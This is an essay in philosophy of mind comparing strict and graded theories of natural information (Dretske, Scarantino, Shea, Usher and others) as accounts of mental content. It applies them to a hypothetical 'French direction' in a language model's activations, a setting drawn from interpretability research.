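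*Covariance II* discusses a similar problem that Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, raised for causal theories. Many cats never cause anyone to think "cat". If only some cats trigger a certain state in your head, a causal theory has to explain why the state is about cats in general and not just those cats. The natural fix is to require only that any cat would trigger the state if it had a fair chance. But a fair chance seems to require that you pay attention and draw the right inferences, which already involve states with content. The researcher would likewise have to say which French prompts are a fair test, although she might be able to do this by excluding prompts of a word or two.

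### Properties that come together

Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, as a matter of scientific law. So when a child learns to recognise water, every sample she correctly responds to carries the information that oxygen atoms are present. Why say she has acquired the concept of water rather than the concept of something containing oxygen?

Dretske answers that she has not become sensitive to oxygen. Her sensitivity depends on which properties of the incoming signals cause her response, and we can identify them by testing her with things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust and air. If she does not call them water, she is responding to the properties that carry information about water, or something close to it.

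This answer works because water always contains oxygen but oxygen can occur without water, so she can be tested on samples that contain only oxygen. If two properties guarantee each other, there are no such samples. Every triangle with equal sides has equal angles and vice versa, so testing a child on triangles could not show which property the child had learned to recognise. In W. V. Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist could not find out which by observing more rabbits.

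Dretske accepts that when two contents are nested in each other, a signal cannot have one without the other. Cohen argues that the result is worse, because Dretske's rule leaves the signal with neither. The fact that a triangle's sides are equal and the fact that its angles are equal are nested in each other, so the rule disqualifies both. Cohen leaves open that the content might be "equal sides or equal angles", but that is nested in each of the two facts, so it seems to fail as well.

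Dretske could amend the rule so that facts that guarantee each other count as a single content. The signal would then have a content again, but a coarser one than a belief has, since someone who has not studied geometry can believe that a triangle has equal sides while doubting that it has equal angles.

The French direction might have the content "this text is in French" or "the next word will be French". These are hard to tell apart because they nearly always go together in ordinary writing. A French sentence followed by "which in English means" should separate them, because the text so far is mostly French but the next word will probably be English.

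### How a content can be false

Dretske's rule has so far left no room for mistakes, because strict information is always true. But people believe false things all the time.

Dretske's solution separates a type of structure from its individual occurrences. The type can have a job that a particular occurrence fails to do, as with blue ink on a map. Nobody assigns jobs to structures in the brain, but Dretske thinks they can acquire them through learning. An adult shows a child birds and things that are not birds, and corrects her, until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. (How this happens is, he says, "as far as I am concerned, a miracle".) The structure then has the content "bird" and keeps it on later occasions. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief, because the aeroplane has triggered a structure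 whose job is to indicate birds.

So the information carried during a learning period fixes the content, and errors become possible afterwards. The general problem is how to separate the causes that fix a content from those that don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its best-known statement is in Fodor's 1984 paper *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Fodor's objection to the learning period in particular was that what would have triggered the structure during learning matters as well as what did.

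*Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* illustrates the objection with mice and shrews. Suppose a child learns to recognise mice, and only mice trigger the relevant state during her lessons. Later, a shrew triggers it. Dretske wants to call this an error. But if a shrew would also have triggered the state during the lessons, the state never depended on mice in particular. It carried the information "mouse or shrew", and the later response is correct. If a shrew would not have triggered it during the lessons, something in the child has changed since, and it is not obvious that the state has kept its old content.

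Dretske could reply that the absence of shrews was a channel condition of the lessons. If the teacher made sure there were no shrews, we could ignore them, as we ignore weak springs in voltmeters, and the state would carry the information "mouse" during learning. But the teacher's choice of examples would then largely determine which concept the learner acquires. A child whose teacher showed her only sparrows would have acquired the concept of a sparrow, and would be making a mistake when she applied it to a robin.

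Cohen reports a similar difficulty, raised by Barry Loewer. A child can learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Her word means aardvarks, although during the learning period it carried information only about pictures of them. In *Covariance II*, the children of a certain tribe must learn to catch mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one, yet the state she has acquired is about mice. The chapter uses the story against Fodor's own theory of content, but the story also counts against the appeal to a learning period.

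Cohen also doubts that there is a principled point at which learning ends, and notes that Dretske cannot define it as the point at which the state acquires its content without arguing in a circle. The account also doesn't explain how an innate state could be mistaken. The seminar notes add that it makes error impossible during learning, which seems backwards, since people make the most mistakes then. A possible reply, also from the notes, is that a learner's early mistakes are failures to do what would be good for her, and not yet false representations. This reply is hard to accept in the case of a child who has half learned what a bird is.

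Adams considers Fodor's criticism successful, and Dretske himself gave up the learning period. In 1988 he proposed that a state has the content F if it indicates F and this fact explains why the state came to control behaviour as it does. In the seminar notes, an animal called Buster runs away from stinging creatures called furms. Learning connected one of his inner states to flight because that state indicated furms. But if harmless model furms would also trigger the state, it indicates "furm or model furm", and Fodor's problem returns. It seems relevant that only real furms sting, but on Dretske's account the state has to indicate furms before its indicating them can explain anything, and strictly speaking this state does not indicate furms.

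*Naturalizing Semantics* similarly concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not explain how natural meaning could give rise to states that can be mistaken. Other philosophers replace learning with natural selection, which at least helps with innate states, or look for some asymmetry among a state's causes. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, more simply drop the requirement of certainty. If a belief needs only to be positively correlated with what it is about, it can sometimes be false. They also identify circumstances in which natural selection would favour a belief with the content X over one with the content "X or Y".

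### Training in place of learning

Could a network's training do what the child's lessons were supposed to do? In one respect a network suits Dretske's account better than a child does. Training ends when the developers stop adjusting the weights, and we can say when that happened without mentioning content. (Later rounds of training complicate this, but each of them also has an end.)

Training would also need to have produced the direction because its readings carried information about French. A correlation with French in the finished network is not enough, since the direction could be a by-product of something else that training favoured. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpreting neural networks, makes this point with an image model. Suppose a vector in the model responds to horses and sometimes to a cow at night. A researcher who goes by correlation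 alone will conclude that it stands for both. But if training optimised the vector to respond to horses, we can say that it stands for horses and that the response to the cow is an error. To tell which is right, the researcher has to study what training selected for as well as what the finished network does.

One reader of the dialogue objected that history is irrelevant. On this view, the response to the cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. Likewise, if a Spanish prompt activates a language model's French direction and leads the model to predict French words, the activation is a mistake, whatever happened in training. But the wrong prediction does not show whether the direction's content was "this text is in French" or "the next word will be French".

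The way language models learn makes that question harder. The child's teacher corrected her about birds, but in ordinary training on text, a model gets feedback on its prediction of the next word, not on which language it is reading. Training might still produce a direction for French, because information about the language helps to predict the next word. Erasing such directions does damage a model's predictions of French text, which is evidence that the direction is useful now and some evidence about why training kept it. A probe's training is more like the child's. The researcher gives it examples labelled "French" and "not French" and adjusts it until it classifies most of them correctly, so Dretske's account applies more naturally to the probe's classifications than to the direction inside the model.

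Even then, the strict view requires the structure to have carried the information "French" by the end of learning. Most trained networks and probes still make some errors on their training data. If the French direction was already giving false alarms like the 45 when training ended, the probability of French given "on" was below 1 throughout. "On" therefore never carried that information in Dretske's sense, so training could not have fixed "French" as its content in the way he describes.

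## The graded view: information as any change in probability

Suppes thought that people allow for the decay of information along a chain and do not conclude that what reaches them is worthless. He also describes asking a friend in real estate about houses for sale in South Palo Alto. The friend's answer is partial and uncertain, but neither of them thinks the friend has given no information.

On the graded view, a signal carries information about a state whenever it changes the probability of that state. This is called correlational information, and it comes in degrees. The figure of 0.68 that disqualified the French direction on the strict view does not disqualify it here.

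### Signals that inform without guaranteeing

Scarantino lists some signals that scientists of the mind routinely describe as informative. A vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about an eagle, a man's frown about his anger, tracks in the snow about a deer, and a honeybee's dance about the location of nectar. None of these signals makes what it is about certain, but each makes it more probable, which seems to be enough for another monkey or person to learn something. If signals carried information only when they made something certain, scientists who explain behaviour by the information an animal receives would nearly always be wrong.

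Experiments on learning support the graded view. Stegmann describes work in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed rats to a tone and an electric shock. When a shock came with 40 percent of the tones and never without one, the rats formed the strongest association that the experimenters' measure could show. At 20 percent, the association was nearly as strong. But when the chance of a shock was 20 percent with or without the tone, the rats hardly associated the two. A shock followed the tone equally often in both 20 percent conditions, but the tone raised the probability of a shock only in the first. The graded view counts that change in probability as information.

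A defender of the strict view could reply that the tone did carry strict information, namely that a shock was now 40 percent likely. This may be right, but the defender would then concede most of the graded view, since the explanation of what the rats learned would depend entirely on the probabilities.

### Scarantino's theory

Scarantino borrows from confirmation theory, which philosophers developed to explain how evidence bears on hypotheses. He treats the signal as the evidence and the state of the world as the hypothesis. Whether the signal supports the hypothesis also depends on what he calls background data.

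The statistician I. J. Good showed why with an example about crows. Suppose you live in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. You see a bird at random, and it is a black crow. This counts against the claim that all crows are black, although seeing a black crow would ordinarily support it. Black crows are about ten times as common in the world that also has a white one, so if the two worlds were equally likely to begin with, the probability that all crows are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

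So for Scarantino information is a relation with three places. Given some background data d, a signal r carries information about whether s is F exactly when adding r to the data changes the probability that it is:

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

Scarantino's d plays the same role as Dretske's k, except that nobody needs to know it. A researcher can ask what information a reading carries relative to the fact that a tenth of the prompts are French, or relative to the supposition that half of them are. The "on" reading carries 2.76 bits in favour of French in the first case and 0.93 in the second. On Scarantino's theory, the figures differ because the information a reading carries depends on d. The difference would be puzzling if information were something stored in the activation.

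Rudolf Carnap noted in 1950 that saying evidence confirms a hypothesis can mean either that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before or that it leaves the hypothesis highly probable. Scarantino calls the change incremental support and the final probability overall support. Either can be high without the other. "On" gives French high incremental support but an overall support of only 0.68. "Off" raises the probability that the prompt is in another language from 0.9 to 0.994, so the overall support is high but the incremental support is only 0.14 bits. Dretske's definition combines the two by requiring the probability both to rise and to reach one.

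For the amount of incremental support, Scarantino uses pointwise mutual information. An example of Dretske's shows why he prefers it to Dretske's own measure. A source can be in one of four equally likely states, and a signal changes their probabilities as follows:

| State | Before the signal | After the signal | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | +1.68 |
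| C | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.06 | −2.06 |

Dretske's measure gives the same value, 0.96 bits, for each of the four states (a surprisal of 2 bits minus a remaining entropy of 1.04 bits), although the signal has made B more than three times as probable and each of the others less than a third as probable.

Dretske thought the most we could say about the content of such a signal was that the source is probably in state B. Scarantino includes everything in the last two columns of the table: how far the signal supports or counts against each state, and how probable each state ends up. The content has to include the changes in probability because every state has some probability even after a signal that changes nothing, and such a signal should have no content. Skyrms records only the changes in his account of signalling, but a monkey deciding whether to run also needs to know how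 probable the eagle is, since an eagle can be more probable than before and still very improbable.

Scarantino gives up Dretske's idea that information exists in the world whether or not anyone could use it. He thinks information exists only relative to data that some receiver has or might have, just as a tree is climbable relative to a squirrel. He insists that information is still objective because, given those data, what a signal carries does not depend on anyone's opinion.

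### Correlations that hold for a reason

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from nearly the same definition, without the explicit background data. An item a being in state F carries correlational information about b being in state G if and only if

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb)

But Shea wants to explain how organisms profit from correlations. For that, a correlation must extend from the cases that an organism or its ancestors learned from to the cases it meets next. He therefore defines a narrower notion, exploitable correlational information. Fa carries it about Gb if and only if one of the following holds throughout some pair of regions, one for a and one for b:

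P(Gb | Fa) > P(Gb) for a univocal reason, or
P(Gb | Fa) < P(Gb) for a univocal reason

A region is usually a stretch of space and time, but it can be any collection of things. One of Shea's examples is a single girl during her adolescence, when one of her facial expressions may go with a certain kind of behaviour. The signal has to raise the probability throughout the region or lower it throughout, because a signal that raised it in some cases and lowered it in others would be useless.

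A reason is univocal if it accounts for the correlation across the whole region. Shea imagines a shade of green that appears on meat when a harmful bacterium is present. Someone who falls ill after eating such meat decides that everything of that shade is poisonous, and stops eating certain leaves too. Leaves of that shade do contain a toxin, which keeps herbivores away. The colour raises the probability of poison in both cases, but for unrelated reasons, so the person is right about the leaves by luck. By contrast, someone who has worked out from a few trees that a tree's rings match its age can date the first 42-ring tree they see, because the same reason explains the correlation in the new case.

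The French direction could mislead in the same way as the green meat. Suppose it activates on French prose because of common French words, and on French price lists because of the commas in the prices. A researcher who had tested it only on prose might rely on it for price lists and get the right answers, but nothing she had learned from the prose would explain her success. She would start getting wrong answers when she reached German price lists, because German prices also have commas.

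Scarantino rejects any such requirement. If your background data include that every coin in a man's pocket is silver, learning that a coin is in his pocket tells you it is silver, even if only chance brought those coins together. He thinks the demand for a reason belongs to the separate question of when we can count on information in the future.

This is partly a dispute about a word, but Scarantino's usage stretches the idea of natural information, which was supposed to exclude coincidences. It is also less helpful than Shea's for neural networks. On Scarantino's definition, a quantity that tracks text length carries information about French, relative to a test set whose French texts happen to be short. The researcher wants to know whether it will still do so on later texts, and to apply Shea's definition she at least has to consider that question.

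The graded view does not specify which region to use. Shea says there are many, some large with a weak correlation and some small with a strong one, and that the one that matters is where the organism actually operates. He doesn't set a minimum strength either. A very weak correlation can be worth acting on if an organism that ignores it could be eaten by a predator.

### Bombs, bacteria and fevers

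Millikan once defended a graded notion but came to think that such theories face serious problems. Scarantino replies to three of her objections.

Correlations seem to require many instances, yet some events that happen only once carry information. The fizzing of a particular bomb carries information about its coming explosion, as Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door does about her being home from school. Scarantino answers that this is a problem only for people who think a probability is a frequency in repeated trials. He thinks of a probability as something that evidence determines, such as a rational degree of belief. It is more rational to believe that Suzy is home if her mitten is on the path than if it isn't, even if the mitten has never been there before.

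The answer works only if the evidence determines a single rational degree of belief. Some philosophers who treat probabilities as degrees of belief deny this, and hold that equally rational people can assign very different probabilities on the same evidence. If they are right, the information a signal carries depends on who receives it, and Scarantino agrees that this would make information subjective.

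Millikan's next objection is that Shea's earlier account of correlational information did not say which population to use when calculating probabilities, and so did not describe anything definite. Some marine bacteria steer by tiny internal magnets, and in the northern hemisphere swimming towards magnetic north takes them down to water with less oxygen, which suits them. Suppose one bacterium's magnets point north. The probability that there is less oxygen in that direction is high if we count bacteria in the northern hemisphere, but lower if we count bacteria everywhere, because the relation is reversed in the southern hemisphere. We could even count only the bacteria in a star-shaped patch of sea around this one.

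*Natural Signs* outlines Millikan's own solution, which is to treat natural information as an affordance, an opportunity that the world offers to a particular animal or species. The relevant population is then the one that the species has sampled. Scarantino likes this proposal and points out that facts about what a species has sampled are one kind of background data. Their views are now close, since both have given up the idea that a signal carries a definite amount of information on its own. Likewise, a researcher who reports how much information a direction in activation space carries also needs to say which prompts the figure is based on.

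Millikan and Scarantino still disagree about false alarms. Millikan says that if Johnny's fever comes from flu, it is not a sign of measles, however strongly fever and measles are correlated. Scarantino accepts that the fever cannot carry the information that Johnny has measles if he doesn't have it. But if the fever makes measles very probable, he holds that it can carry the information that measles is very probable, which is true even if Johnny doesn't have measles.

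He adds a case of his own, in which a patient has a 0.1 chance each of dengue, measles and flu. Given a fever, the chance of dengue is 0.0001, of measles 0.99, and of flu 0.1001. If the patient turns out to have flu, Millikan has to say that the fever was a sign of flu, whose probability it barely changed, and not of measles, which any doctor would have suspected. If the patient has dengue, she has to say that the fever was a sign of dengue, although it made dengue a thousand times less probable. Millikan could avoid the result about dengue, but not the one about flu, by requiring a sign to raise the probability of what it signifies.

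Scarantino's reply also covers the French direction's 45 false alarms. When a German prompt turns the direction on, the reading carries the same information as it does for a French prompt, that French is now 0.68 probable. This is true relative to the researcher's data. Natural information therefore still cannot be false, but this also means that none of the information the reading carries is mistaken about the German prompt. Anyone who wants to call the reading an error has to identify something else about it that is wrong.

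### What a change in probability explains

According to Stegmann, a theory of this kind might explain why changes in probability matter to animals, or it might capture what scientists mean by "information". He thinks Millikan's and Shea's earlier accounts, and a version of Scarantino's theory co-written with Gualtiero Piccinini, are much better at the first.

Even in animal learning, a change in probability is only part of the explanation, because what an animal can learn from a signal also depends on what it already expects and what kind of animal it is. If a rat has learned that a noise precedes a shock, and the experimenter then adds a light to the noise, the rat does not learn to expect a shock from the light alone. The light does raise the probability of a shock, but the rat can already predict the shock from the noise. Quails that fall ill after drinking blue water learn to avoid blue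 water, but those that fall ill after drinking flavoured water do not learn to avoid the flavour.

Stegmann has two kinds of counterexample concerning scientists' use of the word "information". First, animals sometimes learn from a single experience, and researchers describe this as acquiring information, although a single coincidence hardly amounts to a correlation. Second, in one experiment rats learned to avoid a food after X-rays had made them ill, though the food had no tendency to cause the illness. Scarantino could answer this as he answers the case of the mitten, by saying that illness is more probable after that food relative to what has happened to the rat.

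The other counterexample is harder for Scarantino. An eagle alarm call raises the probability of an eagle, but also of a feathered animal, of an object with two eyes, and of other monkeys running into the bushes. Researchers who study vervets mention only the eagle when they describe the information the call carries. According to Stegmann, this is because they equate that information with what the call makes other monkeys think of. Scarantino allows that scientists sometimes mean representation when they say "information", and offers his theory as a starting point for theories of representation. Separating the two tasks seems fair, but it doesn't explain the choice of the eagle.

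### Chains and conjunctions

Suppes's picture of gradual decay fits some chains very well. Suppose 8 percent of the researcher's prompts come from users in France, including half of the French ones, and suppose that the language is all that connects the reading to the country. In other words, once she knows whether a prompt is French, the reading tells her nothing further about where it came from. Philosophers then say that the language screens off the reading from the country. If C is the reading, B the language and A the country, it follows that

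P(A | C) − P(A) = [P(A | B) − P(A)] × [P(B | C) − P(B)] / [1 − P(B)]

The right-hand side is 0.42 × 0.58 / 0.9, or 0.27, so "on" raises the probability that the user is in France from 0.08 to 0.35. That is 2.13 bits, compared with 2.76 for French. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji show that support always shrinks along chains like this one, by any measure of support that meets a weak condition.

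The change in probability shrinks along the chain but does not vanish. If C changes the probability of B, and B changes the probability of A, both brackets are nonzero, and so is their product. But the direction can flip. *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out that two links that each lower a probability need not make a chain that lowers it. In the formula, two negative changes multiply to give a positive one. "On" makes German less probable, and a German prompt is less likely to come from Paris, so if the language screens off the reading, "on" makes Paris more probable.

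Without screening off, a chain can fail completely. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of prompt: French recipes, French news reports, English recipes and English news reports. Let A mean that the prompt is a recipe, B that it is anything except an English news report, and C that it is French.

- C raises the probability of B from 0.75 to 1.
- B raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.67.
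- C leaves the probability of A at 0.5, since half of the French prompts are recipes.

So C carries information about B, and B about A, but C carries none about A. In other cases, C can even rule A out. In an example from Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, learning that a card is a heart makes it certain that the card is red, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2, but learning that it is a heart lowers that probability to 0.

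The graded view therefore has to give up the Xerox principle, but its defenders can explain why the principle seemed so plausible. Roche reports an argument by Tomoji Shogenji that screening off usually holds for testimony, memory and perception, which are the chains people mostly rely on. If you already know whether something happened, a witness's report of it seldom tells you more about its consequences. In a neural network, the complete activations of one layer screen off the earlier layers from the later ones if that layer is the only route between them, but a reading along a single direction does not, because the rest of the layer can carry information past it.

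A signal can also carry information about two facts but not about their conjunction, even without the kind of threshold that Dretske was attacking. Take 100 prompts, of which 10 are French questions, 10 are French statements, 10 are questions in other languages and 70 are neither French nor questions. A signal is on for 2 of the French questions, 9 of the French statements, 9 of the other questions and none of the rest. When it is on, the probability that the prompt is French rises from 0.2 to 0.55, and so does the probability that it is a question. The probability that it is a French question stays at 0.1, so the signal carries no information about the conjunction.

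### Too much information

Information in this sense is also not enough for knowledge. Stegmann considers a signal that raises the probability of an event from 5 to 45 percent. This is a large increase, but anyone who believed the event had occurred each time they received the signal would be wrong more often than right. Someone who concluded "French" from every "on" reading would do better but still be wrong in 45 cases out of 140. Dretske had hoped to reduce knowledge to information, and Scarantino accepts that his own theory cannot do this.

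Information is very common on the graded view. Shea calls his own definition "extremely liberal". *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts an internal state as carrying information about a feature if their mutual information is above zero, and adds a separate condition that the system must be able to exploit that information. A signal carries no information only if it is exactly independent of the state in question, which hardly ever happens in a finite sample. Suppose a direction has nothing to do with language and is on for 140 of the 1,000 prompts. It would show zero information about French only if it were on for exactly 14 of the 100 French prompts, which would happen by chance only about one time in eight.

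Defenders can reasonably reply that tiny amounts do no harm, since the theory also gives the amount. But a researcher who wants to report which facts a layer carries has to leave some out, and if she does this by setting a minimum amount, she again has an arbitrary threshold, though in her methods rather than in the definition of information.

On the graded view, the "on" reading carries information about whether the prompt is French, with 2.76 bits in favour. It also carries information about Spanish. If 40 of the 900 other prompts are Spanish, and 20 of those are false alarms, "on" raises the probability of Spanish from 0.04 to 0.14, which is 1.84 bits in favour. If French and Spanish are the only Romance languages in the sample, the figure for a Romance language is 2.55 bits. French has the highest of these figures, but "on" also makes it certain that the prompt is one of the 140 that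 turn the direction on, which is 2.84 bits in favour.

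## Choosing one content among many correlations

On the graded view, a vervet's eagle call carries information about many things besides eagles, and an "on" reading carries information about many things besides French. A theory of content therefore needs a rule for choosing one of these correlations.

Some philosophers take a signal's content to be whatever correlates most strongly with it. Others choose the correlation that explains how the system succeeds at something. These rules can assign different contents to the French direction, since French may not be its strongest correlate.

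### The strongest partner

Suppose the researcher checks her 1,000 prompts for accented letters, such as é and ñ. She finds them in all 100 French prompts and 33 non-French ones, 133 in total. The direction is on for 95 of these French prompts and all 33 of the non-French ones, or 128 of the 133.

| Candidate | Prompts | Direction on | P(on given candidate) | P(candidate given on) | Bits in favour |
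|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented text | 133 | 128 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 2.78 |
| French | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 2.76 |
| Romance language | 140 | 115 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.55 |
| Spanish | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| Any text | 1,000 | 140 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0 |

The forward probability is the probability of the signal given the candidate, and the backward probability is the probability of the candidate given the signal. Accented text has a slightly higher forward probability than French and a much higher backward probability.

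Neither backward nor forward probability would be a good rule on its own. Backward probability favours broad categories, so "any text" gets a perfect score. Forward probability favours narrow ones. If the network always gives the same reading for the same prompt, each of the 140 prompts that turn the direction on has a forward probability of 1.

The psychologist Marius Usher uses both. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he argues that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state his rule as a pair of inequalities. R represents S only if

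P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other state S′, and
P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representation R′

For R to represent S, S must make R more probable than any other state does, and R must make S more probable than any other representation does. Suppose one group of neurons responds to dogs and another responds to mammals generally. Dogs might activate the mammal neurons more reliably than any other animal does. But a dog is more probable when the dog neurons are active than when the mammal neurons are, so the mammal neurons do not represent dogs.

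Usher derives both inequalities from pointwise mutual information. For a single signal, ranking states by pointwise information is the same as ranking them by forward probability, so those two columns of the table are in the same order.

This lets a signal be wrong most of the time. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, mentions a vulnerable animal that has many false alarms. Suppose the animal is in danger 1 percent of the time, and its alarm state is active in 90 percent of dangerous moments and 5 percent of safe ones. Only about 15 percent of its alarms then occur in danger, but the state still represents danger, because danger makes it far more probable than safety does. For Usher, such mistakes are a normal result of noisy categorisation and don't require a malfunction.

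Eliasmith (2005), in *A new perspective on representational problems*, calls the forward probability the observer's perspective, because an experimenter who shows an animal a stimulus already knows what the stimulus is. He calls the backward probability the animal's perspective, because the animal has to infer the stimulus from only its own neural response. He thinks neuroscientists and philosophers have neglected the animal's perspective. On his rule, the content of a neural response is the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence with it "under all stimulus conditions", taking both perspectives into account. Researchers who study neural networks already use both perspectives. They take the observer's when they average a direction's readings over French prompts, and the animal's when they use a probe to estimate the probability of French from an activation.

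Robert Rupert's 1999 theory uses only forward probability, but it allows only natural kinds as candidates. This excludes artificial candidates such as "one of the 140 prompts that turn the direction on". It may not exclude accented text, because Rupert counts as natural any kind that is useful in a successful science that does not itself appeal to content. A standard strict enough to exclude accented text might also exclude French.

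Under Usher's rule, the direction does not represent French, because accented text makes an "on" reading more probable than French does. It might not represent accented text either. If another direction were on for exactly the 133 accented prompts, the first direction would not represent accented text, because an "on" reading of the other direction would be a more certain sign of it.

A defender of "French" could object that all the French prompts in the sample have accents, while some French sentences, such as "Il fait beau aujourd'hui", do not. The researcher could test the direction on French sentences without accents and on English sentences full of words like "café". If it responded to the French sentences but not the English ones, it could turn out to correlate more strongly with French than with accented text.

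But the result would depend on how many prompts of each kind she included. Usher suggests using a neutral context, in which the situations that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. With two candidates, she could use equal numbers of prompts with each combination of language and accents. It is much less clear what a neutral context would be when there are hundreds of candidates.

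### Mimics, faces and colours

Artiga and Sebastián argue that these theories still cannot handle some frequent mistakes. Their example uses droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose that 40 percent of these insects are bees and 60 percent are droneflies, and that each insect has a 0.6 chance of producing a state in a predator's brain. Whenever the predator is in this state, it leaves the insect alone. The state seems to represent bees, or something dangerous, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator passes up a harmless meal. But 60 percent of the insects that produce the state are droneflies, and bees are no more likely than droneflies to produce it, so Usher's rule does not select bees. If bees then evolved to look a little less like typical bees, the rule would favour droneflies.

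Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. This seems unfair to Usher's comparison between bees and droneflies, which uses forward probabilities and so does not depend on how many of each there are. If bees produced the state 61 percent of the time, they would still rank above droneflies even if droneflies were ten times as common. The difficulty comes from how well droneflies mimic bees.

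One response is to accept the result. Rupert considers females whose mate-choosing state correlates better with males of another species, and suggests that the state might represent those males. Another response is that the predator represents only things that look like bees. Artiga and Sebastián answer that people can certainly think about bees, and could even if most of the insects they took for bees were droneflies.

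The "bee-looking thing" reply also brings back the worry about doorbells and eardrums, because a signal usually correlates best with whatever is closest to it in the causal chain. Activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists think represents faces, probably correlates better with activity earlier in the visual system, and perhaps with face-looking things, than with faces. The strongest-partner rule would then give it the wrong content. In a neural network, the activations in one layer can completely determine a reading in the next. The set of earlier activations that produce an "on" reading then has forward and backward probabilities of 1, so the rule would assign that set as the content instead of French or accented text.

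Eliasmith excludes anything that an internal computation connects to the signal. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations in terms of representations, so we would need to know what represents what before we could apply the rule. This is less of a problem for a neural network, where we can exclude everything after the input without deciding which parts are representations. But doing so leaves accented text as a candidate, because the accents are in the input. It also prevents a direction from representing anything about the network itself.

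A rule that selects one winner also has trouble with signals that represent more than one thing. Some physically different mixtures of light, called metamers, affect the eye's three types of cone cell in the same way. If one mixture were slightly better than another at producing a neural response, under Usher's rule the response would represent only that mixture, though it seems to represent either. Conversely, two signals may represent the same thing, as when vision and hearing both track an object's path. Under the rule, only the more informative signal could represent it. Similarly, if a language model had several directions for French, at most one could represent French.

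Rupert's amendment for the first problem is that if several kinds are about equally good at producing a signal, and much better than all the rest, the signal represents any of them. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this treats systematic mistakes as ambiguity, so the predator's state would mean "bee or dronefly" when it should mean "bee". The amendment also helps little with the French direction. French and accented text have almost the same forward probability, well above Spanish, so the direction would represent "French or accented text", which picks out the same 133 prompts as "accented text".

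Finally, everything that carries information has a strongest correlate, including tree rings and puddles, which presumably do not represent anything. Usher and Eliasmith could leave another theory to explain what makes something a representation. Artiga and Sebastián suspect that such a theory would have to appeal to functions, and that functions might also help with mimics and faces.

### The correlation that explains success

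Shea starts with what he calls task functions, such as catching food, for a frog. A task function is an outcome that a system produces in a range of circumstances, and that has become stable because it helped the system's ancestors reproduce, helped the system itself survive, or brought it rewarding feedback. A designer's intention can also give a system a task function.

An internal state represents a condition if it carries what Shea calls unmediated explanatory information about that condition. This means that the correlation between the state and the condition helps explain how the system performs its task functions, and the explanation does not rely on a further correlation between that condition and another one.

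In his reply to critics, Shea gives the example of a rat that sees food from a location L in a maze and takes an efficient route to it. One of the rat's place cells, which are neurons that respond to particular locations, is active at the time. Its activity correlates with three things:

- The rat is at L.
- There is a little black dot on the floor.
- Certain landmarks are visible at certain angles.

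The rat's route leads to the food because the rat is at L, and getting the food reinforces the process that chose the route. The dot and the landmarks can explain this only if we add that they make it likely the rat is at L. So the cell represents being at L, even if its activity correlates more closely with the landmarks.

This rule would also favour "French" over "accented text". Suppose training kept the French direction because it helped the model predict French words. Its correlation with accented text helped only because accented text is usually French. The direction's content can therefore be French even though it correlates more strongly with accented text.

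But "the next word will be French" seems to explain the success even more directly, since the language of the text so far helps with prediction only because French texts usually continue in French. Shea's treatment of processes with several steps may help. In one of his cases, the brain combines neural states that correlate with colour and others that correlate with local motion to produce a state that correlates with an object's direction of motion. Only the object's direction of motion explains why reaching for it succeeds. The earlier states still represent colour and local motion, because those correlations explain how the later state comes to correlate with the object's direction of motion. Likewise, an activation direction in a middle layer could represent that the text is in French if it helps produce a later state that represents what the next word will be.

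Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts that Shea has found an objective way to choose one content among many correlations. A frog snaps at flies when a certain state occurs in its visual system. Flies cause the state, but so do small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. Shea prefers an explanation that mentions nutritious flying objects because it is more direct. Egan says it is more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. All three causal relations are equally real, and a preference for simple explanations is a fact about us rather than the frog.

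Shea answers that the causes of stabilisation do not depend on anyone's interests. The frog survives because there is a fly where its tongue lands, and the fly's black colour does not contribute to this. Similarly, an object's mass tips a scale and its volume does not, even if the two are closely correlated. He admits that it may be indeterminate whether the relevant cause is a fly or a flying nutritious object.

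This seems to be a good answer about blackness, but the remaining indeterminacy could be a problem. Usher's earlier objection to theories based on biological functions was that being a fly matters to the frog only because flies are nutritious. If a frog could tell flies from mosquitoes but ate both, such a theory might have to give its two states the same content. Shea can reply that some internal states do not have contents as precise as those of our words. Egan instead concludes that scientists could explain the frog's success without content, by citing the correlations directly. On her view, saying that a state represents flies is a useful shorthand for some of those correlations, and the label "French direction" would be the same kind of shorthand.

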